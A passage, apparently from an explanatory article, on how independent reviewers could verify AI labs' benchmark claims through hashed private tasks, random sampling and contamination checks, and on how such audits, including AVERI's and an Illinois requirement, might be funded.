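The lab that reported 68% on its coding set, for instance, could let a reviewer check that result without making the tasks public. Before testing, the lab would publish the set's design and the hashes of its tasks. The reviewer could then choose 50 tasks at random, read the old and new models' attempts, search the training data for similar tasks and rerun both models with the same tools and time limits. The lab would agree in advance to let the reviewer publish the conclusions, along with a list of anything the lab had withheld.

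Somebody also has to pay the reviewer. AVERI accepts no cash from leading AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models, and it wasn't paid for the Google pilot. This arrangement may be hard to sustain as demand grows. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits of their compliance every year. If developers can choose their own auditors, they may prefer lenient ones. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested two alternatives, according to MINT Research. AI companies could pay into a shared fund, or each could pay for its own audit while somebody else chooses the auditor.
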